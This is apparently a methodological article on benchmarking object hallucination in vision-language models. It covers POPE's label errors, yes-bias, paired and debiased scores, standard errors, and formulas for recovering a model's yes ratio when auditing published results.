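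In each split, POPE labels about 139 questions "yes" when the right answer is "no", so it penalizes models that answer correctly and credits those that say the object is there. In the random split, only about five questions are wrongly labelled "no". Someone who gave the relabellers' answers, and POPE's answers on the ambiguous questions, would get 95.2% accuracy on this split with a yes ratio of 45.5%. InternVL2.5-26B has 41 more "yes" answers that POPE scores as correct than this person would, so at least 41 of those answers must be about objects that aren't there.

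These errors can hide the effect of tuning. On the random split, the preference-tuned InternVL2.5-26B-MPO says "yes" more often than its base model. By POPE's labels, it gives 37 more correct yes answers and 47 more false alarms, and accuracy slips from 94.7% to 94.4%. By RePOPE's labels, it gives 7 more correct yes answers and 66 more false alarms, and accuracy falls from 95.7% to 93.5%.

POPE could exaggerate how much worse a model gets when it says "no" more often. In Lee's runs, RLAIF-V lost about 190 correct yes answers, some of which may have been to the 139 mislabelled or 207 ambiguous questions.

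The correction also changes the ranking of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. These are F1 scores averaged over the three splits:

| Model | Yes ratio on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0 | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0 | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8 | 89.7 (4) | 91.1 (12) |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 53.8 | 89.4 (5) | 90.6 (15) |
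| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7 | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.9 | 87.9 (13) | 92.8 (5) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2 | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) |

Most models that said "yes" to more than half of the questions fell in the ranking, and several that said it less often rose. But a low yes ratio didn't guarantee a large rise, since PaliGemma-3B had the lowest, at 40.2%, and moved only from 17th to 14th.

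After correction, the right answer is "yes" for 41.8% of the random questions, 43.7% of the popular ones and 44.2% of the adversarial ones, so a model that answers "yes" half the time does so too often. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered "yes" to 40.6% of the random questions in Lee's runs, may lean toward "no" by only two or three points instead of nine.

The formulas for balanced labels no longer apply. If π is the share of questions whose right answer is "yes":

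```
accuracy  = π·H + (1 - π)·(1 - F)
yes ratio = π·H + (1 - π)·F
F1        = 2π·H / (π + yes ratio)
```

On the random split, always answering "yes" now gives an F1 of 58.9% instead of 66.7%, and always answering "no" gives an accuracy of 58.2% instead of 50%. Balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, stays at 50% for both.

RePOPE keeps POPE's questions, so a tester who has saved the replies can rescore them without rerunning any model. It does not remove the effect of a shift in a model's threshold for answering yes, and its questions are no harder than POPE's.

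### A lean toward one answer

A model that always gives the same answer gets half of POPE's questions right. Paired tests give such a model no credit, because they group questions with opposite answers and count a group as correct only if every answer in it is right.

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has two questions for each image, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". Its stricter measure, accuracy+, is the percentage of images for which a model gets both right. Each of the 14 subtasks is scored out of 200 by adding accuracy and accuracy+.

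*NaturalBench* (2024) tests models on groups of two questions and two images, in which changing either the question or the image changes the answer. Question accuracy requires the right answer to one question for both images, image accuracy requires the right answers to both questions about one image, and group accuracy requires all four answers to be right. LLaVA-1.5-7B's group accuracy is 12.7%, the same as the baseline that Wadhawan and colleagues report, so their NaturalBench scores are evidently group accuracies.

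The next table gives the expected scores of two models that ignore the image. The NaturalBench scores cover only the yes/no questions, which make up 5,800 of the 7,600 English items.

| Measure | Always "yes" | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy | 50 | 50 |
| POPE F1 | 66.7 | 50 |
| MME accuracy | 50 | 50 |
| MME accuracy+ | 0 | 25 |
| MME subtask score, out of 200 | 50 | 75 |
| NaturalBench question or image accuracy | 0 | 25 |
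| NaturalBench group accuracy | 0 | 6.3 |

Some real models score like this. Fu, Chen and colleagues report that PandaGPT had 50% accuracy and 0% accuracy+ on counting, position, colour and reading text, which can happen only if it gave the same answer to both questions about every image. Flipping a coin would earn 750 points on MME's ten perception subtasks, slightly more than the 734 that MiniGPT-4 scored before HA-DPO. On NaturalBench, the InstructBLIP model built on Vicuna-7B answers 59.1% of single questions correctly but only 4.0% of groups, fewer groups than coin flips would get right.

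NaturalBench has a stronger design than MME. MME asks two different questions about one image, so a model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording. The answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time, and the answer to the same question about furniture is always "no". NaturalBench asks the same question about two images, and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on it even after training on the benchmark's questions and answers without the images.

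MME's object-existence part is also small, with 30 images, so one wrong answer lowers the score by 5 points out of 200. Five models had already reached 195 in the 2023 results. It also helps to check which measure a paper used, since *Beyond Logits* (2026) describes MME's scoring as accuracy on individual questions, which still gives an always-yes model half the marks.

Paired scores still depend on the threshold, as the earlier NaturalBench calculation showed, and can be more sensitive to it than accuracy is. For a model with a d' of 2, equal spreads and independent errors, moving the threshold c from 0 to −0.5 lowers accuracy by 2.9 points and the share of pairs answered correctly by 6.3 points.

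*NaturalBench* includes a variant that avoids this problem. For each group of four, it moves the threshold until the model gives each answer twice. This "debiased" group accuracy measures whether the model ranks the right combinations above the wrong ones, so adding the same constant to all the margins can't change it. Debiasing raised group accuracy from 14.4% to 49.7% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 40.5% to 75.6% for GPT-4o. Part of the rise occurs because the task is easier, since random ranking gets one group in six right.

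The debiased score uses the knowledge that exactly two answers are "yes", so it doesn't measure how well a model would answer a single question. But it is well suited to comparing a tuned model with its base model. Debiased scores for both versions of LLaVA-1.5-13B would help show whether VaPR's gain came from better perception.

HallusionBench measures bias toward "yes" or "no" with the yes-percentage difference, which is the share of questions a model answers "yes" minus the share whose correct answer is "yes". The figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B in Chan and colleagues' attention experiment imply that this difference fell from +48 percentage points to +18. A difference of zero doesn't mean that the answers are right, because 100 wrong "yes" answers and 100 wrong "no" answers cancel out. Testers can calculate the same difference for RePOPE, using its corrected share of "yes" labels instead of POPE's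 50%.

AMBER's yes/no part reportedly treats "no" as the positive class in its F1. That scoring adds little, because testers can calculate the F1 for "no" from POPE's counts. AMBER's different images and wider range of questions are better reasons to use it.

### Easy or narrow questions

In *To See or To Please*, from March 2026, seven of nine models exceed 85% accuracy on POPE, with scores between 85.2% and 88.5%. With 600 questions per model, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the test can hardly rank these seven. Correcting the labels doesn't leave more room for improvement, since the two best models on RePOPE's random split, Ovis2-4B and Ovis2-8B, already reach 96.6%.

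Neuhaus and Hein suggest adding DASH-B (2025), which has a design similar to POPE's but harder questions about absent objects. These questions produce more false alarms, which makes an improvement easier to detect. But as on POPE's adversarial split, a model can also remove more false alarms just by raising its threshold for answering yes, so the yes-matched comparison is at least as necessary for a gain on DASH-B as for one on POPE.

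Pham and Schott (2024), in *H-POPE*, extended POPE's format to colour, material and shape. Each image gets two questions about objects and four about attributes. The hardest wrong attributes belong to something else in the same picture, as when the question is whether a road sign is green and the green thing is a tree. These are the results with randomly chosen wrong answers:

| Model | Accuracy, objects | Accuracy, attributes | Yes ratio, objects | Yes ratio, attributes |
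|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.8 | 57.2 | 93 | 45 |
| LLaVA | 80.9 | 66.6 | 62 | 51 |
| InstructBLIP | 85.8 | 72.2 | 55 | 37 |

InstructBLIP leans toward "yes" on objects and toward "no" on attributes. Its accuracy and yes ratio imply that it says "yes" to only about 59% of the true attributes and to about 15% of the false ones. Tuning that made it say "no" more often could therefore help on objects and hurt on attributes, and POPE would show only the improvement on objects.

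An error on H-POPE isn't always a hallucination. In one example from Pham and Schott, a fence is labelled as both iron and metal, so the answer "No, the fence in the image is made of metal" counts as wrong when the question is about iron. The model was wrong to rule out iron, but it recognised that the fence was metal.

Preference tuning can also move accuracy on POPE-style questions and on other questions in opposite directions. *To See or To Please* describes a DPO run that trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer successful step-by-step reasoning to wrong answers. Accuracy on complex reasoning rose by 24 points, but accuracy on questions from POPE fell from 85.4% to 46.3% as the model became cautious on nearly all of them.

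High accuracy also doesn't show that a model uses the image. The same paper replaced each photograph with a black image and counted how often the model invented content instead of refusing to answer. Another DPO run trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer answers given with the real image over answers given with the black one. Overall accuracy fell only from 72.1% to 71.1%, but the share of black images for which the model invented content rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. A tester can try this on POPE by counting "yes" answers to black images, all of which are false alarms.

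### The yes/no format

Tuning may change how a model answers questions without changing how it describes pictures, or the reverse. When Li and colleagues introduced POPE, they compared models' answers with their captions. Objects the models answered "no" about almost never appeared in the captions, and the models nearly always answered "yes" about objects that did appear.

Both results are easier to achieve than they look. Very short captions leave out most objects, whether or not the model would say they are present, and InstructBLIP's captions averaged about eight words in Li and colleagues' tests. A model that always answers "yes" will do so for every object in its captions.

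A more informative check on a tuned model is to count the real objects that it mentions in a caption but then denies when asked. MiniGPT-4 denied 73 of the 1,034 objects it had mentioned, though that figure doesn't separate real objects from invented ones. If, after tuning, a model denies a larger share of the real objects it mentions, it has probably become more reluctant to say "yes" without losing the ability to recognise them.

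OPOPE scores only captions. In *HALC*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ask the model for a detailed description and then check it for the objects named in POPE's questions. A mention counts as "yes" and an omission as "no". The method also works for systems that rewrite finished captions and can't answer questions.

A caption can leave out an object that the model sees perfectly well, so Chen and colleagues give recall little weight. They replace F1 with:

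```
F_beta = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall),   with β = 0.2
```

This means omissions barely lower the score. Suppose a model's captions mention 44% of the objects present with 92% precision, which gives a score of 88.3%. If tuning halves recall to 22% and removes every false object, the score is 88.0%, although F1 falls from 60% to 36%.

Chen and colleagues' results for MiniGPT-4 show a milder case. Their decoding method, HALC, scores 86.9%, and LURE, which revises finished captions, scores 86.8%, but LURE has higher accuracy (68.1% against 66.8%). Calculating from accuracy and precision, LURE's captions mention about 40% of the objects present, and HALC's mention about 37%.

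Their reason for discounting recall is fair when assessing how much a single model sees, but weaker when comparing a tuned model with its base model. Both models are given the same images, prompt and list of objects, so a large drop in recall means the tuned model describes less.

CHAIR has a similar weakness. A model can improve on either measure by leaving out whatever it has the lowest confidence in, and most of the tuned LLaVA-1.5 checkpoints mention fewer kinds of object than the base model. A caption score should therefore be reported with the share of labelled objects that the captions mention. It is fairer to compare a tuned model's captions with base-model captions shortened until they mention the same share, as in Lee's experiments.

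### Which test to add

| Doubt about a POPE result | Test to add | What to compare | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels hide or exaggerate the change | RePOPE | Balanced accuracy, and yes ratio against the corrected share of "yes" labels | Effect of the threshold; little room for improvement |
| The model repeats one answer whatever the image shows | NaturalBench; MME's accuracy+ as a quick check | Group accuracy, or both answers right for one image | Paired scores also change with the threshold |
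| A paired gain comes from a moved threshold | NaturalBench's debiased scores | Group accuracy with two answers of each kind | Accuracy on single questions |
| Both models score too high to separate | DASH-B | Recall and false-alarm rate, against a yes-matched base | Behaviour outside object questions |
| The change is limited to objects | H-POPE; AMBER's yes/no part | Accuracy and yes ratio for each type of question | Whether an error is a hallucination or a confusion between overlapping words |
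| The answers don't depend on the image | POPE questions with black images | Share of "yes" answers | Whether the model reads real images correctly |
| The change is limited to yes/no answers | Captions, scored with CHAIR or OPOPE | False objects and object recall, at equal recall if possible | Objects the model sees but doesn't mention |

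## Reporting a comparison and checking a published one

A paper's POPE comparison should let readers work out how often each model answered yes (its yes ratio) and how well the base model would have scored with a different threshold, even if the paper includes other tests. Many published tables leave out this information, though some still contain enough to calculate the yes ratio.

### What to report

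Each item in this table applies to both the base model and the tuned one.

| Item | What a reader can then rule out |
|---|---|
| Counts of the four outcomes in each split | The result depends on the choice of metric, or the models answered different questions |
| Yes ratio in each split, next to accuracy | A change in how readily the model says yes went unnoticed |
| Question files, exact prompt, chat template and readout | The evaluation moved the yes ratio, not the training |
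| Replies with no clear answer, separately for present and absent objects | The script misread a new style of reply |
| Decoding method and numerical precision | One model lost points to sampling, or near-ties caused a small difference |
| Accuracy difference from the yes-matched base, with its interval and the share of identical answers | A constant shift in the margins would do as well (if the interval lies above zero) |

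The counts take up one line per model. Neuhaus and Hein print them for all 17 of their models, and these are two of the lines for the adversarial split:

| Model | Present, yes | Present, no | Absent, yes | Absent, no | Yes ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1,402 | 98 | 361 | 1,139 | 58.8 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 1,439 | 61 | 506 | 994 | 64.8 |

The tuned model gave 182 more yes answers, 37 of them correct and 145 false alarms. These are net changes, so counting how many answers switched in each direction requires the saved answers to each question.

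Published scores for untuned models show why the settings matter. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports 84.1% accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on COCO's random split with greedy decoding, while Zhu and colleagues report 94.1% for the same model and split. A tuned version that scored 90% would look like an improvement over the first baseline but a decline from the second. The lower accuracy comes with a precision of 99.7% and an F1 of 81.1%, which together imply that the model missed almost a third of the objects present.

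### Summarising the yes ratio

Liu and colleagues report the yes-ratio gap, which is the distance of the yes ratio from 50%:

```
gap = |Y - 1/2|
```

The absolute gap between a model's yes ratio and 50% doesn't show whether the model leans toward yes or no. A gap of 7.6 points can mean a yes ratio of 57.6% or 42.4%, so a model's yes ratio can fall by 15.2 points while the gap stays the same.

A small gap also doesn't mean the answers are right, since flipping a coin gives an expected yes ratio of 50%. In Liu and colleagues' results for InstructBLIP on COCO's random split, visual contrastive decoding has a gap of 0.5 points and an accuracy of 84.5%. Another decoding method, HALC, has a larger gap of 2.1 points but a higher accuracy of 89.7%.

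Averaging the yes ratio over splits also risks hiding bias, because a lean toward no in one split can offset a lean toward yes in another. In Neuhaus and Hein's results, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral says yes to 46.7% of the random questions, 49.2% of the popular ones and 53.1% of the adversarial ones. The average is 49.7%, which looks almost perfectly balanced. Averaging the three distances from 50% gives 2.4 points, which shows that the model leaned in at least one split, but not which way. The simplest solution is to report the yes ratio for every split.

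### How large a difference chance can produce

If a model has an accuracy of 85% on 3,000 independent questions, the standard error is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 3,000, or 0.65 percentage points. The real standard error is larger because there are six questions about each photograph. If r is the correlation between a model's correctness on two questions about the same photograph, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 5r). With r = 0.1, it would be 0.80 points.

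If the results of two models with about this accuracy are treated as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.92 points, so a gain of less than about 1.8 points could easily be chance. But both models answer the same questions, and many are easy or hard for both. A paired test uses only the questions that exactly one model gets right. If there are D such questions among the 3,000, the standard error of the accuracy difference is about √D / 3,000, again ignoring the grouping by photograph.

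Lee's agreement figures show how much more precise a paired comparison is. HA-DPO and its yes-matched base disagreed on about 177 adversarial questions, which gives a standard error of 0.44 points. CSR and its yes-matched base disagreed on about 18 random questions, which gives 0.14 points. HA-DPO's yes-matched base got about 23 more questions right than HA-DPO did. That difference is 1.7 standard errors, which is borderline, and Lee's interval from resampling whole images only just excludes zero.

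The splits share their present-object questions, so a tuned model that happens to do well on those questions gains in all three. A gain in all three is therefore weaker evidence than gains on three independent sets of questions would be. For Lee's base model, treating the 9,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.36 points for the average accuracy, while counting the present-object answers only once gives 0.55.

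These errors account only for the choice of questions. Retraining the model with a different random seed could also change the result, and one checkpoint isn't enough to measure by how much.

### Recovering a missing yes ratio

Accuracy and F1 together determine the yes ratio on a balanced split. Solving the earlier formula, 1 − F1 = 2(1 − A)/(1 + 2Y), for Y gives:

```
Y = (1 - A) / (1 - F1) - 1/2
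```

Jayakumar and Thilak report results that can be used to check the formula. LLaVA-1.5-7B has an accuracy of 83.07% and an F1 of 82.21% on their adversarial split, so the formula gives a yes rate of 0.1693 / 0.1779 − 0.5, or 45.2%. The model answered yes to 1,356 of 3,000 questions, which is also 45.2%.

The formula also recovers the direction of the bias, toward yes or no, which the yes-ratio gap omits. Liu and colleagues report these results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO, first with greedy decoding and then with their energy-guided decoding. Their method reads the answer from the layer with the lowest energy score, a measure of how reliable that layer's output is.

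| Split | Accuracy | F1 | Published gap | Recovered yes ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 86.0 → 85.8 | 86.4 → 84.6 | 3.0 → 7.6 | 53.0 → 42.4 |
| Adversarial | 79.1 → 82.9 | 81.0 → 82.0 | 9.8 → 4.8 | 59.8 → 45.2 |

The recovered ratios match all four published gaps. On the adversarial split, the gap shrank by 5 points, but the yes ratio fell by almost 15 points, so the answers went from leaning yes to leaning no.

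The formula has three limits:

- It assumes that half of the labels are yes. For any other share π, replace ½ with π. On RePOPE's random split, where π is 41.8%, Ovis2-4B has an accuracy of 96.6% and an F1 of 95.9%. Leaving ½ in the formula gives a yes ratio of 33%, when the true one is 41.9%.
- Like the formula it comes from, it doesn't work for averages of F1. InternVL2.5-26B's averages over the three splits (89.5% and 90.1%) give 56.1% instead of 54.0%.
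- Rounding matters more for better models. With scores printed to one decimal place, the recovered ratio can be off by 0.7 points when both scores are near 85%, and by 2 points when they are near 95%. On the random split, InternVL2.5-26B's accuracy and F1 both round to 94.7%, which gives 50.0%, while the counts give 48.7%.

If a paper gives recall, Y = H − A + ½ is the better choice, because it also works for averages. Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold*, report average recall and accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 with and without a method that redirects its attention. With the method, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 85.2% and recall fell from 90.4% to 85.7%. By the formula, the yes ratio fell from 63.7% to 50.5%.

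### Auditing published tables

*Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) mainly reports accuracy for its decoding method and adds F1 scores as a check. It argues that competitive F1 scores make it unlikely that the accuracy gains come from trivially avoiding yes answers. F1 falls steeply when a model answers "no" to nearly everything, but a competitive F1 score doesn't rule out a milder shift toward "no". In Liu and colleagues' adversarial results, accuracy and F1 both rose while the yes ratio fell by almost 15 points. The F1 scores are more useful for recovering the yes ratio than for this check.

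*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a reader can learn from accuracy and F1 on another benchmark. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 with a method called AVES-DPO, in which object detectors and larger vision-language models find errors in the model's description of an image. The model then corrects the description and adds details it had missed, and DPO trains it to prefer the new version to the old one.

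For AMBER's yes/no questions, Lim and colleagues report accuracy (A) and F1 but no yes ratio. If AMBER's F1 treats "no" as the positive class, as described earlier, then (1 − A)/(1 − F1) equals the share of "no" labels plus the share of "no" answers. The share of "no" labels is the same for every model, so subtracting the base model's value from the tuned model's gives the change in the share of "no" answers, even if the reader doesn't know the share of "no" labels. SENTINEL, in the table below, is another preference-tuned model.

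| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Change in share of "no" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.8 | 83.0 | |
| SENTINEL, 7B | 80.3 | 85.2 | +8.4 |
| AVES-DPO, 7B | 82.3 | 86.9 | +10.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 80.4 | 83.7 | |
| SENTINEL, 13B | 81.4 | 84.7 | +1.3 |
| AVES-DPO, 13B | 80.4 | 83.3 | −2.9 |

Rounding could account for up to about 1.6 points of each change. (If "yes" were the positive class, the last column would show changes in yes answers instead.) Lim and colleagues ran all six models themselves, probably with the same settings. They took several other rows in the same results table, including the one for visual contrastive decoding, from earlier papers, so comparisons between those rows and the base model are less reliable.

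The smaller AVES-DPO model gained 3.5 points of accuracy while its share of "no" answers rose by about 10 points, so about two-thirds of the net change consisted of corrections. Either a higher threshold for answering "yes" or better recognition could produce that. The captions suggest that a higher threshold played some part, because the share of an image's objects that they mention fell from 50.5% to 40.8%, even though the preferred descriptions included extra details meant to prevent this. The larger model's accuracy didn't change, and it seems to have said "no" slightly less often.

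The LLaVA-RLHF results that Zhu and colleagues reprint show why an audit has to check the decoding method. LLaVA-RLHF beats their LLaVA-1.5 baseline, which was probably sampled, by 2.6 points of accuracy on the random split and 2.0 on the popular one. But it is 3.2 and 1.7 points worse than the greedy results that *Revisit What You See* gives for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which are 89.1% and 85.6%. Readers may need to look up which decoding method a baseline's name refers to. Jiao and colleagues, for example, explain in their description of the baselines that "Regular" means sampling.

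Accuracy alone can suggest a change in threshold if a paper reports it for each split. Recall is the same in every split, so a tuned model that loses accuracy on the random split and gains it on the adversarial one has probably raised its threshold for answering yes. Qwen2.5-VL shows this pattern with Zhu and colleagues' own method, which adds information about the whole image to each part of it. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.2% on the random split and rose from 87.8% to 89.0% on the adversarial one. Unless false alarms became more common on the random split, recall must have fallen by at least 1.9 points.

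If a paper gives only F1, as Qiu and colleagues do for POPE, the reader has to ask for the counts or run the checkpoint.

### From a higher score to a justified claim

Suppose that a tuned model's accuracy rose and its yes ratio fell. The following steps lead to a claim that the evidence supports.

1. Check that both models answered the same questions with the same prompt, readout and decoding. If they didn't, rerun the base model before crediting the gain to tuning.
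2. Compare the gain with its paired standard error. If the gain is less than about two standard errors, report the change in the yes ratio and say that accuracy did not measurably change.
3. Calculate both models' recall. A higher threshold can't raise recall, so if recall rose by more than chance while the false-alarm rate fell, the tuned model recognises these objects better.
4. If recall fell or stayed about the same, compare the tuned model with the yes-matched base. Claim better recognition only if the interval for the difference lies above zero.
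5. Without the margins, calculate the break-even slope, which is the drop in z(H) divided by the drop in z(F). For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a value near or above 0.67 means that a shifted threshold could account for the whole gain. A much lower value is evidence of better recognition. For other models the slope is usually unknown, and only a value well below any plausible slope would settle the matter.

Liu and colleagues' result on the adversarial split is an example, although their method changes the decoding and not the training. The gain of 3.8 points is too large to be chance. Recall fell from 88.9% to 78.1% and the false-alarm rate from 30.7% to 12.3%, so the third step is inconclusive. The break-even slope is 0.68, almost exactly the slope estimated from Lee's runs, so a higher threshold for answering "yes" could explain the entire gain. These results support the claim that energy-guided decoding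 makes LLaVA-1.5-7B answer "no" more often, which raises its accuracy by 3.8 points on the adversarial split and lowers it by 0.2 points on the popular one. Claiming that the model recognises objects better would require a comparison with the yes-matched base.
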